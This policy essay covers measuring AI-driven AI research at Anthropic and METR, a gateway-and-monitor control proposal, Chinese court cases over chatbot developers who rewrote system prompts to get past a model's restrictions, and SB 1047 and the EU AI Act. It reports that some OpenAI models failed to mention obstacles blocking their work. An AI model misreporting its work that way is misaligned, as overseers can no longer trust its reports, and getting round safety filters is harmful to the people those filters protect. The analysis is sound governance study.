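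Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) provides a more direct measure, using three indicators: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated it on a scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved).

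By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads when it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between Claude and staff, and none was fully autonomous. The growth is more convincing than the 26% figure itself, because a grader from the same family as the model it grades may be too generous or too harsh. A constant bias would not by itself produce such a large rise in six months.

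At Anthropic, software checked more than a billion decisions by agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed finished work and flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to a person. People still set the direction, but they read very little of the agents' work.

### METR's assessment

None of these numbers measures how much faster the models themselves are improving, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though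 Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted the growth of that score before and after October 2025 and found that it had since grown 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

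Including Anthropic's unreleased models made a real difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could have seen one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The data from internal models rule out that reading. Any law that applies only after a company releases a model would leave the regulator with only the public evidence.

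METR guessed that AI help accounted for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would have contributed about 0.8 of the increase, and the company would have reached only 1.2 without it. The 80% describes the current pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

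The attribution is the weakest part for outside readers, who can partly check the benchmark trend but have to take the 80% on trust because the reasons for it are missing. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say which important evidence it had to leave out, and it was free to publish its main conclusions. But it acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

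What is known of Anthropic's private figures suggests that it publicly understated how much AI was speeding up its research, even though it was about to sell shares to the public and so had a reason to exaggerate. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

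The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On November 10 Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models.

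### Who is the "self"?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" refers to, a question that applies to all of these loops. The agent in autoresearch is no better after a night's work, because it improves a different and far smaller model. AlphaEvolve speeds up the training of later Gemini models but does not help design them. At Anthropic, Claude and a large staff work together to improve Claude. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and says that this has not happened.

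Salvaggio has a deeper doubt about whether it will. Much of the recent progress comes from training that rewards models for answers a program can check, so models have improved most at coding and mathematics. Choosing which question to investigate has no such check. He also argues that many copies of one model lack the variety that research needs, and that a closed loop of them would converge on the same ideas. He cites a study that gave agents the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, and had the human researchers grade the results. The agents could build the experiments, but they continued with failed approaches because they did not recognise the failure.

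This is a good argument against expecting the loop to close soon. It is a weaker argument that progress will stay slow, because a loop that includes people can also accelerate. METR measured the doubled pace at a company where people still chose the projects and AI did none of the measured kinds of task entirely alone. In May 2026, METR had already criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation.

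How much faster must researchers be working for progress to double? Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in two steps. She is on METR's staff but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If compute provides a share $s$ of normal progress and keeps growing as before, better methods have to arrive faster by a factor of

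$$\frac{2-s}{1-s}$$

for the total to double. That gives 2.5 if compute provides a third of normal progress and 3 if it provides half, which is the range she uses. She widens it to 2–3 because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, so between 4 and 9. Cotra thinks the true figure may now be nearer 10, since each discovery makes the next one harder and AI has to help more and more just to hold the new pace.

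That is well above Kwa's figure of 2.5, which comes from an earlier quarter and assumes that AI helps only with code. These differences may account for much of the gap. Staff at Anthropic informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's earlier trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about the same amount.

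METR's result can prove only so much, because it covers well-specified tasks, where Salvaggio would expect gains because the work can be checked. But if human judgment were a strict bottleneck, the eightfold rise in code would be hard to explain. In Kwa's model, a team that needs code and judgment in fixed proportions, and used to split its time equally between them, could use at most twice as much code as before. Either judgment is a looser constraint than that, or much of the new code is of little use. Only the company has the data needed to tell which.

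### Which part a law could point to

The weights being trained are an awkward target for a law here. Autoresearch discards the weights from each experiment and keeps an edited text file. AlphaEvolve's faster code made the next Gemini cheaper to train, but nothing in Gemini's weights would show why. A law could instead target the weights of the model that proposes the changes, and require its developer to test how well it does AI research. This would cover Claude and Gemini, including versions used only internally, without needing to define a loop. But it would treat a model that could speed up research the same whether or not anyone used it for that.

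A rule on drivers would work less well. AlphaEvolve, which tuned Gemini's training code, also works on pure mathematics and encryption, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* lists three open-source systems of the same type. Autoresearch's driver is a page of English that anyone could rewrite from memory. Anthropic has no single driver for an inspector to examine.

The scorer is more informative because it shows what the loop is for. AlphaEvolve is a tool for AI research when its evaluator times Gemini's training code, but a tool for mathematics when the evaluator checks a geometric construction. A statute could therefore define the activity as an automated search whose score measures how well a model performs or what it costs to train. The definition would need a minimum size to avoid covering hobbyists with a graphics chip. Some cases would still be unclear. The evaluator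 for Google's data-centre rule measured how well jobs fit onto machines, which benefited other work as well as AI training. And where staff decide which ideas to keep, as they often do at Anthropic, there may be no scorer. A narrower rule could copy the one good precaution in autoresearch and forbid an agent to edit the code that grades it.

Computing power is easier to measure, but the usual thresholds count only the operations that went into a finished model, not the experiments that led to it. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a trigger based on a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing. This would count the experiments too and would exclude Karpathy's project without a special exemption, but it would not distinguish research by people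 from research by AI.

That leaves the company's practice, meaning how much of its research AI leads, how fast its models improve and who reviews the agents' work. Anthropic's three indicators and METR's assessment show that an outsider can measure some of this, but much depends on the company's consent, since Anthropic chose the indicators and decided what METR could publish. A regulator with a legal right to the full evidence could at least see the reasoning behind the 80%. But estimates of the same acceleration would still range from 1.1 to 2.9, which is too wide for a duty that begins at exactly 2.

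*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) avoids that number by regulating how the work proceeds. Under its proposal, every action of a research AI would pass through a gateway, ordinary software that records the action and can block it. People would sort the expected actions by risk before a project began. Routine actions would go ahead without delay. Changing the next model's training process or evaluations, or creating any successor model, would require a written case and human approval. A monitoring model from a rival company would check every non-routine action and report to an outside panel. If a monitor froze a run, only a member of that panel could restart it.

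This plan suits a large laboratory but doesn't address a small group with a graphics chip, which could hardly be expected to build a gateway. Under it, AlphaEvolve's new rule for block sizes would presumably count as a change to the training process, although it shortened training by only 1% and didn't change how Gemini behaves. If every such improvement needs a written case, the approvals will either slow the company a great deal or become a formality. Agents at Anthropic already make over a billion decisions a month, so how well the plan works depends almost entirely on which decisions count as routine.

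## The AlienChat conviction in Shanghai

The gateway that Ginns and colleagues propose would act before anything had gone wrong, whereas a criminal court asks who caused a harm after it has happened. Two courts in Shanghai have considered that question in the case of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model. The judges had to decide whether the app's developers had "produced" the obscene text that the model wrote in conversation with users.

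### From complaint to final verdict

AlienChat offered young people in China intimacy and emotional support from AI characters. According to the trial judgment, as summarised in 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026), the developers began work on the app in May 2023. They connected it to a language model from abroad, wrote system prompts for it and released it that June. Police detained them in April 2024 after a user complained, and the service stopped. By then it had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and had collected 3.63 million yuan (roughly half a million dollars) in membership fees.

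Police examined 12,495 passages of chat from 150 paying users chosen at random. They classed 3,618 passages (29%) as obscene and found at least one in the chats of 141 users. The app had generated more than four million passages, according to 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026). The 29% rate may not hold for all of those passages, because the sample left out free users, who made up about four-fifths of all users.

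In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted both developers of producing obscene materials for profit. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. They appealed, and in a final verdict on December 3, 2026, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court kept the sentences but changed the offence to producing and disseminating such materials.

The authorities had trouble deciding which crime this was. 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, lists the offences they named at each stage, using one of the two defendants as the example for the early ones:

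| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of an information network |
| Police detain the defendant | Producing obscene materials |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Producing and disseminating; illegal use of a network |
| Police send the file to prosecutors | Producing; illegal use of a network |
| Prosecutors bring charges | Disseminating |
| Trial verdict | Producing |
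| Appeal verdict | Producing and disseminating |

"Disseminating" would fit an app that only passes a model's text to a reader, much as a website hosts other people's films, while "producing" means that the developers are the source of the text. The prosecutors charged only dissemination, but the trial court found production, mainly because of the system prompts.

### Did the prompts cause the text?

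The trial court found that the developers had written and rewritten the system prompts to overcome the model's moral restrictions, which enabled the model to keep producing obscene content. The court also considered how AlienChat ranked its characters by popularity and rewarded the people who wrote them, which drew more users into chatting. The app's review process covered only the characters' backgrounds, according to Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*. Nobody properly reviewed what users typed or what the model replied, which broke China's interim rules on generative AI services.

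The developers said they had changed the system to make conversations livelier and more emotional, not to make pornography. On appeal, their side also questioned whether the prompts had affected the obscene content at all. This argument has some merit. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the model must already have been able to write such text. If users could have got the same replies without the developers' prompts, the developers had done little more than connect users to a model with weak restrictions.

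An experiment could test this, and the defence lawyer Zhou Xiaoyang asked the appeal court for one. A simple version would send the users' messages to the same model twice, once with AlienChat's system prompt and once with a plain one. If the shares of obscene replies are $p_1$ and $p_0$, the fraction of the obscene text that the prompt accounts for is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

The police sample puts $p_1$ at about 29%. If the plain prompt gave 4%, AlienChat's prompt would account for about 86% of the obscene text, but if it gave 25%, the share would be only 14%. The replay would be imperfect, because users would have written tamer messages if the chatbot's replies had been tamer. It would still be better evidence than an argument about how language models work in general.

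The appeal court adjourned in January 2026 to consider whether it needed an expert. In May it heard from an expert it had chosen, who mainly addressed technical points such as whether the model had obvious defects. The judges evidently did not think any such defects excused the developers. Newspapers reported the verdict but not the reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges thought the prompts had caused most of the obscene text or only some of it.

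### Control over the output

A court in Yuyao, in neighbouring Zhejiang province, set out the principle more fully in a similar case. 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes how a former AI programmer at a large games company and five others got past a model's filters, partly by rewriting its system prompt. They then sold erotic chat and images through ready-made characters. The service generated more than 370,000 still images and took in about $24,000. Examiners judged more than 9,000 of a sample of 12,500 stills to be obscene. The six received prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

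The defendants pointed out that users had picked the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built in advance, so the defendants had substantive control over the output and their conduct had directly caused it. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge who handled the case, said that developers cannot excuse themselves by calling the technology neutral. Zhu also warned against relying on raw counts in sentencing, because AI can generate huge numbers of images at a click, and wanted courts to distinguish public distribution from closed exchanges with a single user.

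Both courts in effect assigned responsibility to whoever shaped the behaviour. Under this approach, it doesn't matter whether a scaffold adds an ability or only reveals one. The developers were responsible because they deliberately removed a restraint and sold the result.

Control is a difficult basis for responsibility because it is a matter of degree. Every developer of a chatbot app builds the framework in which its users type. If that were enough to make developers responsible, one who left all the filters in place would have to answer for whatever a determined user got past them. In Yuyao, the deliberate attack on the filters was decisive, and the aim of the product was plain. AlienChat is a harder case because most of the sampled passages were not obscene and, if the developers' account of their motives was true, the obscene ones were a side effect that they profited from and failed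 to check for.

### Whether the boundary mattered

Sun and colleagues, writing before the appeal verdict, cite AlienChat as a case where the distinction between model and system had real consequences. They read the trial judgment as blaming the system's developer rather than the underlying model, because components of the system had elicited the behaviour. This reading fits their definitions, which put a system prompt outside the model.

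The court may not have needed the distinction. The foreign company that made the model was not a defendant, so the judges did not have to clear it of blame. If the developers had left the prompt alone and trained a small adapter on erotic fiction, they would have changed the model itself by Sun and colleagues' definitions. They would have shaped its behaviour at least as much, and the verdict would surely have been the same. In Yuyao, the judge even said the defendants had "trained" the model into a tool for crime, though much of their work was rewriting prompts. This loose wording does little harm in a criminal trial, but it could decide who has to comply with a statute that sets different duties for people who train models and people who build apps.

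The line between model and system matters more when a regulator wants to fix the problem. Shutting down AlienChat removed the prompts and characters, which ended the behaviour. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, which the data protection authority imposed over OpenAI's use of personal data in training. The authority let ChatGPT return after OpenAI added disclosures to the service, but the data may still have been embedded in the model, and changing the service could not remove it.

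Companies can also use the boundary in their defence. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition system from up to three billion images, argued that its recognition algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of faces. It could keep operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute that split mainly to differences in privacy law, so the argument may have had little effect.

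### When a scaffold improves behaviour

A scaffold can also make a model behave better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI added to its Codex scaffold substantially reduced these omissions.

OpenAI makes both the models and Codex, so it alone is responsible in this case. But another company might run GPT-6.2 Astra in its own scaffold without those instructions, and its agent might report a job as finished when a missing file had stopped it. OpenAI's training produced the tendency, while the other company left out a known remedy. Both companies shaped the behaviour, so asking who shaped it doesn't settle which of them is at fault.

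AlienChat was an easier case because its developers had written the words that changed the model's behaviour. Someone can be blamed for leaving words out only if they already had a duty to include them, or at least to test the agent and notice the problem. The Xuhui court could rely on such a duty when it criticised AlienChat's review process, because the interim rules already required more. For coding agents, a law would have to specify whether the model's developer must pass on such instructions or whoever builds the scaffold must find out that they are needed.

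### Private loops and public scaffolds

The AlienChat investigation began with a user's complaint and relied on chat records that police could sample. A company's private improvement loop has no outside users to complain. Its immediate result is a better scaffold or a cheaper training run, neither of which harms anyone in itself. Any harm may come from a later model, after hundreds of changes by different people and programs. An investigator could trace the cause only if the company had recorded those changes as they were made.

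Optimizers cause a further problem, because the trial court relied on the developers having written and modified the prompts themselves. If the owners of a companion app had a program rewrite its system prompt every night and keep whichever version sold the most memberships, the prompt could well drift toward sexual content without anyone asking for it. The Yuyao court's idea of control would probably still cover the owners, because they chose the score and kept the results. But their intent would be much harder to prove than that of developers who typed the prompts themselves.

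The developer of a public scaffold may never have met the person who misuses it. If a stranger downloads a general-purpose scaffold and adds a prompt that removes a model's restrictions, the stranger has shaped the model's behaviour. The original developer runs no service, collects no fees and can't see the output. OECD's *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content* (2026) does record Chinese convictions of suppliers who sold AI tools and tutorials for making pornography, but those sellers had advertised an illegal purpose, unlike the developer of an ordinary coding scaffold.

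Some Chinese proposals and rules would act earlier. *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (Cao, 2026) reports that Wang Xiaohua, a legal scholar in Shanghai, has argued that companion apps should regulate their prompt settings during development. This would regulate part of the scaffold directly, before any user had seen an obscene reply. China also brought in rules on humanlike AI interaction on July 15, 2026. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba began removing user-created agents from their Doubao and Qwen services before the rules took effect. The companies acted without waiting for a court to find any agent harmful, and presumably removed many harmless ones too. But these rules cover AI that talks to people as if it were human, so they would be an odd fit for a driver that edits training code overnight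 on a company's own machines.

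## California's SB 1047 and models combined with other software

The Shanghai courts convicted the people who assembled AlienChat and left aside the company that trained its model. California's legislature took nearly the opposite approach in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have placed duties on whoever trained the largest models, including duties about what other people might later build around them, such as scaffolds. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so no court interpreted it.

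### What counted as a derivative

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) starts from the "covered model", defined until 2027 as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. After that, the text lets a state agency change the number of operations but not the dollar figure. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) produces a new covered model if it takes at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and costs more than $10 million.

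SB 1047 defined a "post-training modification" as any change to a covered model's capabilities "by any means". Its examples were fine-tuning, removing safeguards, giving the model access to tools or data, and integrating it into other software. A scaffold usually does the last two. A rewritten system prompt probably also counted if it changed what the model could do.

SB 1047 defined a "covered model derivative" as an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy with modifications other than fine-tuning, a copy with a limited amount of fine-tuning, or a copy combined with other software. Sun and colleagues would call the last of these an AI system. The bill therefore covered systems too, but under a term that tied them to the model's developer.

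Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, a newsletter article from July 2024, put the price of 10²⁶ operations at roughly $100 million. At that price, the definitions apply as follows to someone who downloads a covered model:

| What the person does with the copy | Status under the bill | Who has the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it unchanged | Derivative | Original developer |
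| Puts it in a scaffold with tools | Derivative | Original developer |
| Fine-tunes it for $30,000 (3 × 10²² operations) | Apparently neither | Unclear |
| Fine-tunes it for $20 million (2 × 10²⁵ operations) | Derivative | Original developer |
| Fine-tunes it for $40 million (4 × 10²⁵ operations) | New covered model | The person who fine-tuned it |

The gap for cheap fine-tuning looks like a drafting mistake. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. At 2024 prices, only jobs costing between $10 million and $30 million met both conditions. Once 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost less than $10 million, no job could. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, reads the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for all the cheaper fine-tuning, which is surely what the drafters wanted. A court might have agreed,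 since the bill was to be read liberally and a cheaply fine-tuned model running in a scaffold is arguably still a copy "combined with other software".

### The developer's duties

The bill imposed duties only on a "developer", apart from some rules for operators of large computing clusters, auditors and contractors. A developer was anyone who initially trained a covered model, or who fine-tuned one on a large enough scale to create a new covered model. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol and then follow it. The protocol had to include tests of whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks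 on critical infrastructure or conduct by a poorly supervised model that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

The bill required the developer to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, which would be hard to do without trying the model in several scaffolds. The developer also had to explain how the tests addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to make such modifications, or to create another covered model, in a way that might lead to a critical harm. This nearly describes the loops in which Claude edits scaffolds or helps to build the next Claude. But the bill only required the developer to explain how it would test for that danger, and set no rules for the software that runs the loops.

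The developer had more duties to meet before it made the model available to others or used it for anything except training, evaluation or compliance with the law. It had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place for the model and its derivatives. It could not go ahead with the use or release if an unreasonable risk remained. Internal use triggered these duties too, so a company would probably have had to do the assessment before using a new model to work on code for its successor.

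The bill excluded harms from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the other software's ability" to cause or enable them. Suppose criminals shut down a power grid with existing malware and use a covered model only to translate the ransom note. The exclusion would apply because the malware would have worked without the model. It would rarely help the developer of a model that runs an agent, because the scaffold can do very little without a model. If the model's own contribution was material, a harm could count whether the scaffold had added a dangerous ability or merely revealed one the model already had.

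### A stranger's scaffold

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing power to train a covered model, then publishes the weights. A stranger downloads them and runs the model in a powerful agent scaffold that someone else wrote for ordinary security testing. Over several days the agent breaks into an electricity company's network and causes $600 million of damage.

The model in its scaffold is a derivative, and the damage is large enough to count as a critical harm. A court would then ask whether the model materially contributed to that harm. An expert could put a small, freely available model in the same scaffold and see whether the attack still worked. If it did, the developer would have a good defence. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, apparently from the bill's sponsors, says judges would probably ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway.

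Even if the model did contribute, the developer would be liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care. The bill required courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how its precautions compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. A developer that had tested the model only as a chatbot, when good agent scaffolds were already public, would struggle to show reasonable care. If it had instead tested the model with safeguards removed, tried several strong scaffolds and found that the model fell far short of such an attack, it would probably escape liability even if a later scaffold proved its tests wrong.

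The developer had to re-evaluate its safeguards every year, but it could not recall weights that strangers had already downloaded. Its duty to be able to shut the model down applied only to copies it controlled, and its duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours probably didn't cover a stranger's copy either. Both duties would have applied if the stranger had paid to use the model on the developer's servers.

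If the developer had been careless, the state's attorney general could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, which here is $20 million. The electricity company could not sue under the bill, but it could sue for negligence under existing law. Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that this law already applied to developers of models of any size. Only the developer had a duty concerning the scaffold under SB 1047, though it might never have seen the scaffold. The scaffold's author and the stranger had no duties under the bill, but the stranger would face criminal charges under other laws.

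### Howard's objection

Many critics thought that this responsibility for other people's derivatives would stop companies from publishing the weights of large models. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-wrote an early paper on fine-tuning language models, set out the technical argument in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024). He published it in June, while an earlier draft of the bill was before the state Assembly. He distinguishes releasing a model, which means handing over its weights and code, from deploying it, which means building and running a system that uses it.

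In his account, weights and code only turn one list of numbers into another. Harm can follow only when someone deploys the model by connecting its output to something. A deployed system can have filters, monitoring and human review, but anyone who downloads a released model can leave them out.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour with very little computation. Howard's example is Qwen 2, a Chinese model whose output called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang a lie. Other people fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of its original training time, and the answers from the resulting model, Dolphin, included a description of the camps and an estimate of a million or more detainees. A proposal at the time would have left the original developer responsible for any version whose fine-tuning used less than a quarter of the original computation.

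Two days later, in *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047* (2024), Howard concluded that nobody can reasonably guarantee the safety of a model that is not yet part of a system. If the law requires such a guarantee before release, no developer above the threshold can publish its weights. Companies such as OpenAI, which mostly sell access and keep their weights private, would lose little.

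Howard also found that the draft took its definition of an "artificial intelligence model" from definitions of AI *systems*. He proposed changing "model" to "system" throughout, adding up the training compute of all the models in a system, and regulating only deployment, including deployment inside a company. The legislature didn't take this advice. The bill's final text used the disputed wording to define "artificial intelligence" and left "artificial intelligence model" undefined.

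### Reasonable care

The bill's supporters answered the general objection partly by changing the text. The draft had required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. By early August it said that this did not mean certainty. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) still complained in a joint letter that the phrase was open-ended and that developers would find it difficult or impossible to certify what users might do. The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that nobody could foresee every harm.

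The supporters also argued that developers could test for foreseeable modifications. According to the section-by-section summary, the tests had to account for someone making the model more dangerous. The sponsors wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, their answers to common questions about an earlier draft, that a developer could publish any covered model after testing it and reasonably determining that it lacked certain highly hazardous capabilities.

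This is a good answer to the claim that the bill demanded a guarantee. A developer can't control what strangers do with its model, but it can learn a lot about the worst they could do today. It can train away the model's refusals, try the best available scaffolds and measure how far the model gets with an attack. If the model fails by a wide margin, releasing it is reasonable. Another critical article, *Blenders versus bombs*, compares a model to an electric motor and says nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. But an engineer can tell from the motor that it is too weak to move a tank, and tests can similarly show that a model is too weak to carry out an attack.

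Howard's argument is much stronger for a model that fails those tests. A company can filter requests and watch for misuse on its own servers, so reasonable care might still allow it to sell access to such a model, but it cannot attach those safeguards to published weights. Wiener was right that SB 1047 did not ban open release in general, but in practice the bill would probably have barred the open release of models with dangerous capabilities while sometimes allowing closed versions of the same models. Some supporters were content with this. Understanding AI quotes Mowshowitz as saying that if the bill stopped such releases, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped".

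The same article points out that a model that helps attackers find weaknesses in software might help defenders even more. The amendments did not settle whether a developer could use this as a defence in court. American courts often weigh benefits when they decide whether a risk was unreasonable, but a cautious company lawyer might well advise against a release that nobody could undo.

Developers also have to test models with good scaffolds. The Darwin Gödel Machine's final scaffold roughly tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench, so a developer that tested a model only in a crude scaffold could miss most of what it can do. The bill did not say how large a margin to leave for scaffolds that did not exist yet. The next annual review can correct an underestimate if the model stays on the company's servers, but if the weights are published, the first estimate has to remain accurate for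 as long as people keep copies.

Howard's alternative would have done little about the attack on the electricity company, because it would put the duty on the stranger, who was already committing a crime. He accepts this, and says that rules on systems would only keep well-meaning people from causing harm by accident. Such rules would be more useful inside companies, where a large model that rewrites training code under a driver's control would count as a deployed system with its own duties, even if no customer ever used it.

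### The veto and what came after

In vetoing the bill, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people use AI, including whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He did not mention derivatives or open release. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI and its capabilities were developing.

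The complaint about size looks stronger now than it did at the time. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the company's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and good scaffolds seem to help weaker models most. From 2027 the state agency could have lowered the threshold for operations, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed. Still, this was a better reason to widen the bill than to veto it, since the veto left the largest models uncovered as well. The complaint about use is weaker, because a model can help someone attack a power grid even if its developer meant it only for answering emails.

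A narrower California law, SB 53, followed in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that it kept the exclusion for harms from combined software when the model did not materially contribute. It also defined "deploy" to include making a model available for others to combine with software. The law kept whistleblower protections, a plan for a public computing cluster, and the definition Howard had criticised, of an AI model as a "machine-based system". The legislature dropped the categories of derivative and post-training modification and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Large developers now have to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but SB 53 does not specifically require them to test what scaffolds built by others could add.

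## The EU AI Act's line between model and system

SB 1047 covered scaffolds by extending a law about models to whatever people combined with them. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate duties for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A scaffold falls under the duties for systems. This leaves open how the Act applies when a new scaffold makes a system far more capable without changing the model inside it.

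### Why there are two sets of rules

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021 as something close to a product safety law, with duties that depend on what a system is for. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes four groups. The Act bans a few practices, such as detecting employees' emotions at work without a medical or safety reason. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those for border control. Their providers must manage risks, keep logs, arrange human oversight and register the systems in an EU database. Chatbots and deepfakes need a disclosure that AI is involved. All other systems, estimated at 85% of the total when the Act was proposed, carry no duties.

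A general-purpose model can't be classified by a single use. The same model may power a homework helper, a bug-fixing agent and a tool for checking visa applications, each built by a company that knows little about how the model was trained. The legislators therefore added duties for the model's developer. *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the law, gives legal certainty as the reason for distinguishing models from systems. It describes models as essential components of AI systems that need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The Act takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD but, as Sun and colleagues point out, it defines "general-purpose AI model" without defining "AI model".

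Under Recital 97, the duties for a model continue to apply after someone builds it into a system. A company that sells a product containing its own model has the duties for both the model and the system. If one company supplies the model and another builds the product, the supplier is the "provider" of the model and the builder is the provider of the system.

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

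Not all of these rules apply yet. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to leave time for technical standards, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. The dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the model duties; disclosure duties for chatbots and similar systems |
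| 2 December 2026 | Watermarks on AI-generated content |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for a list of sensitive uses |
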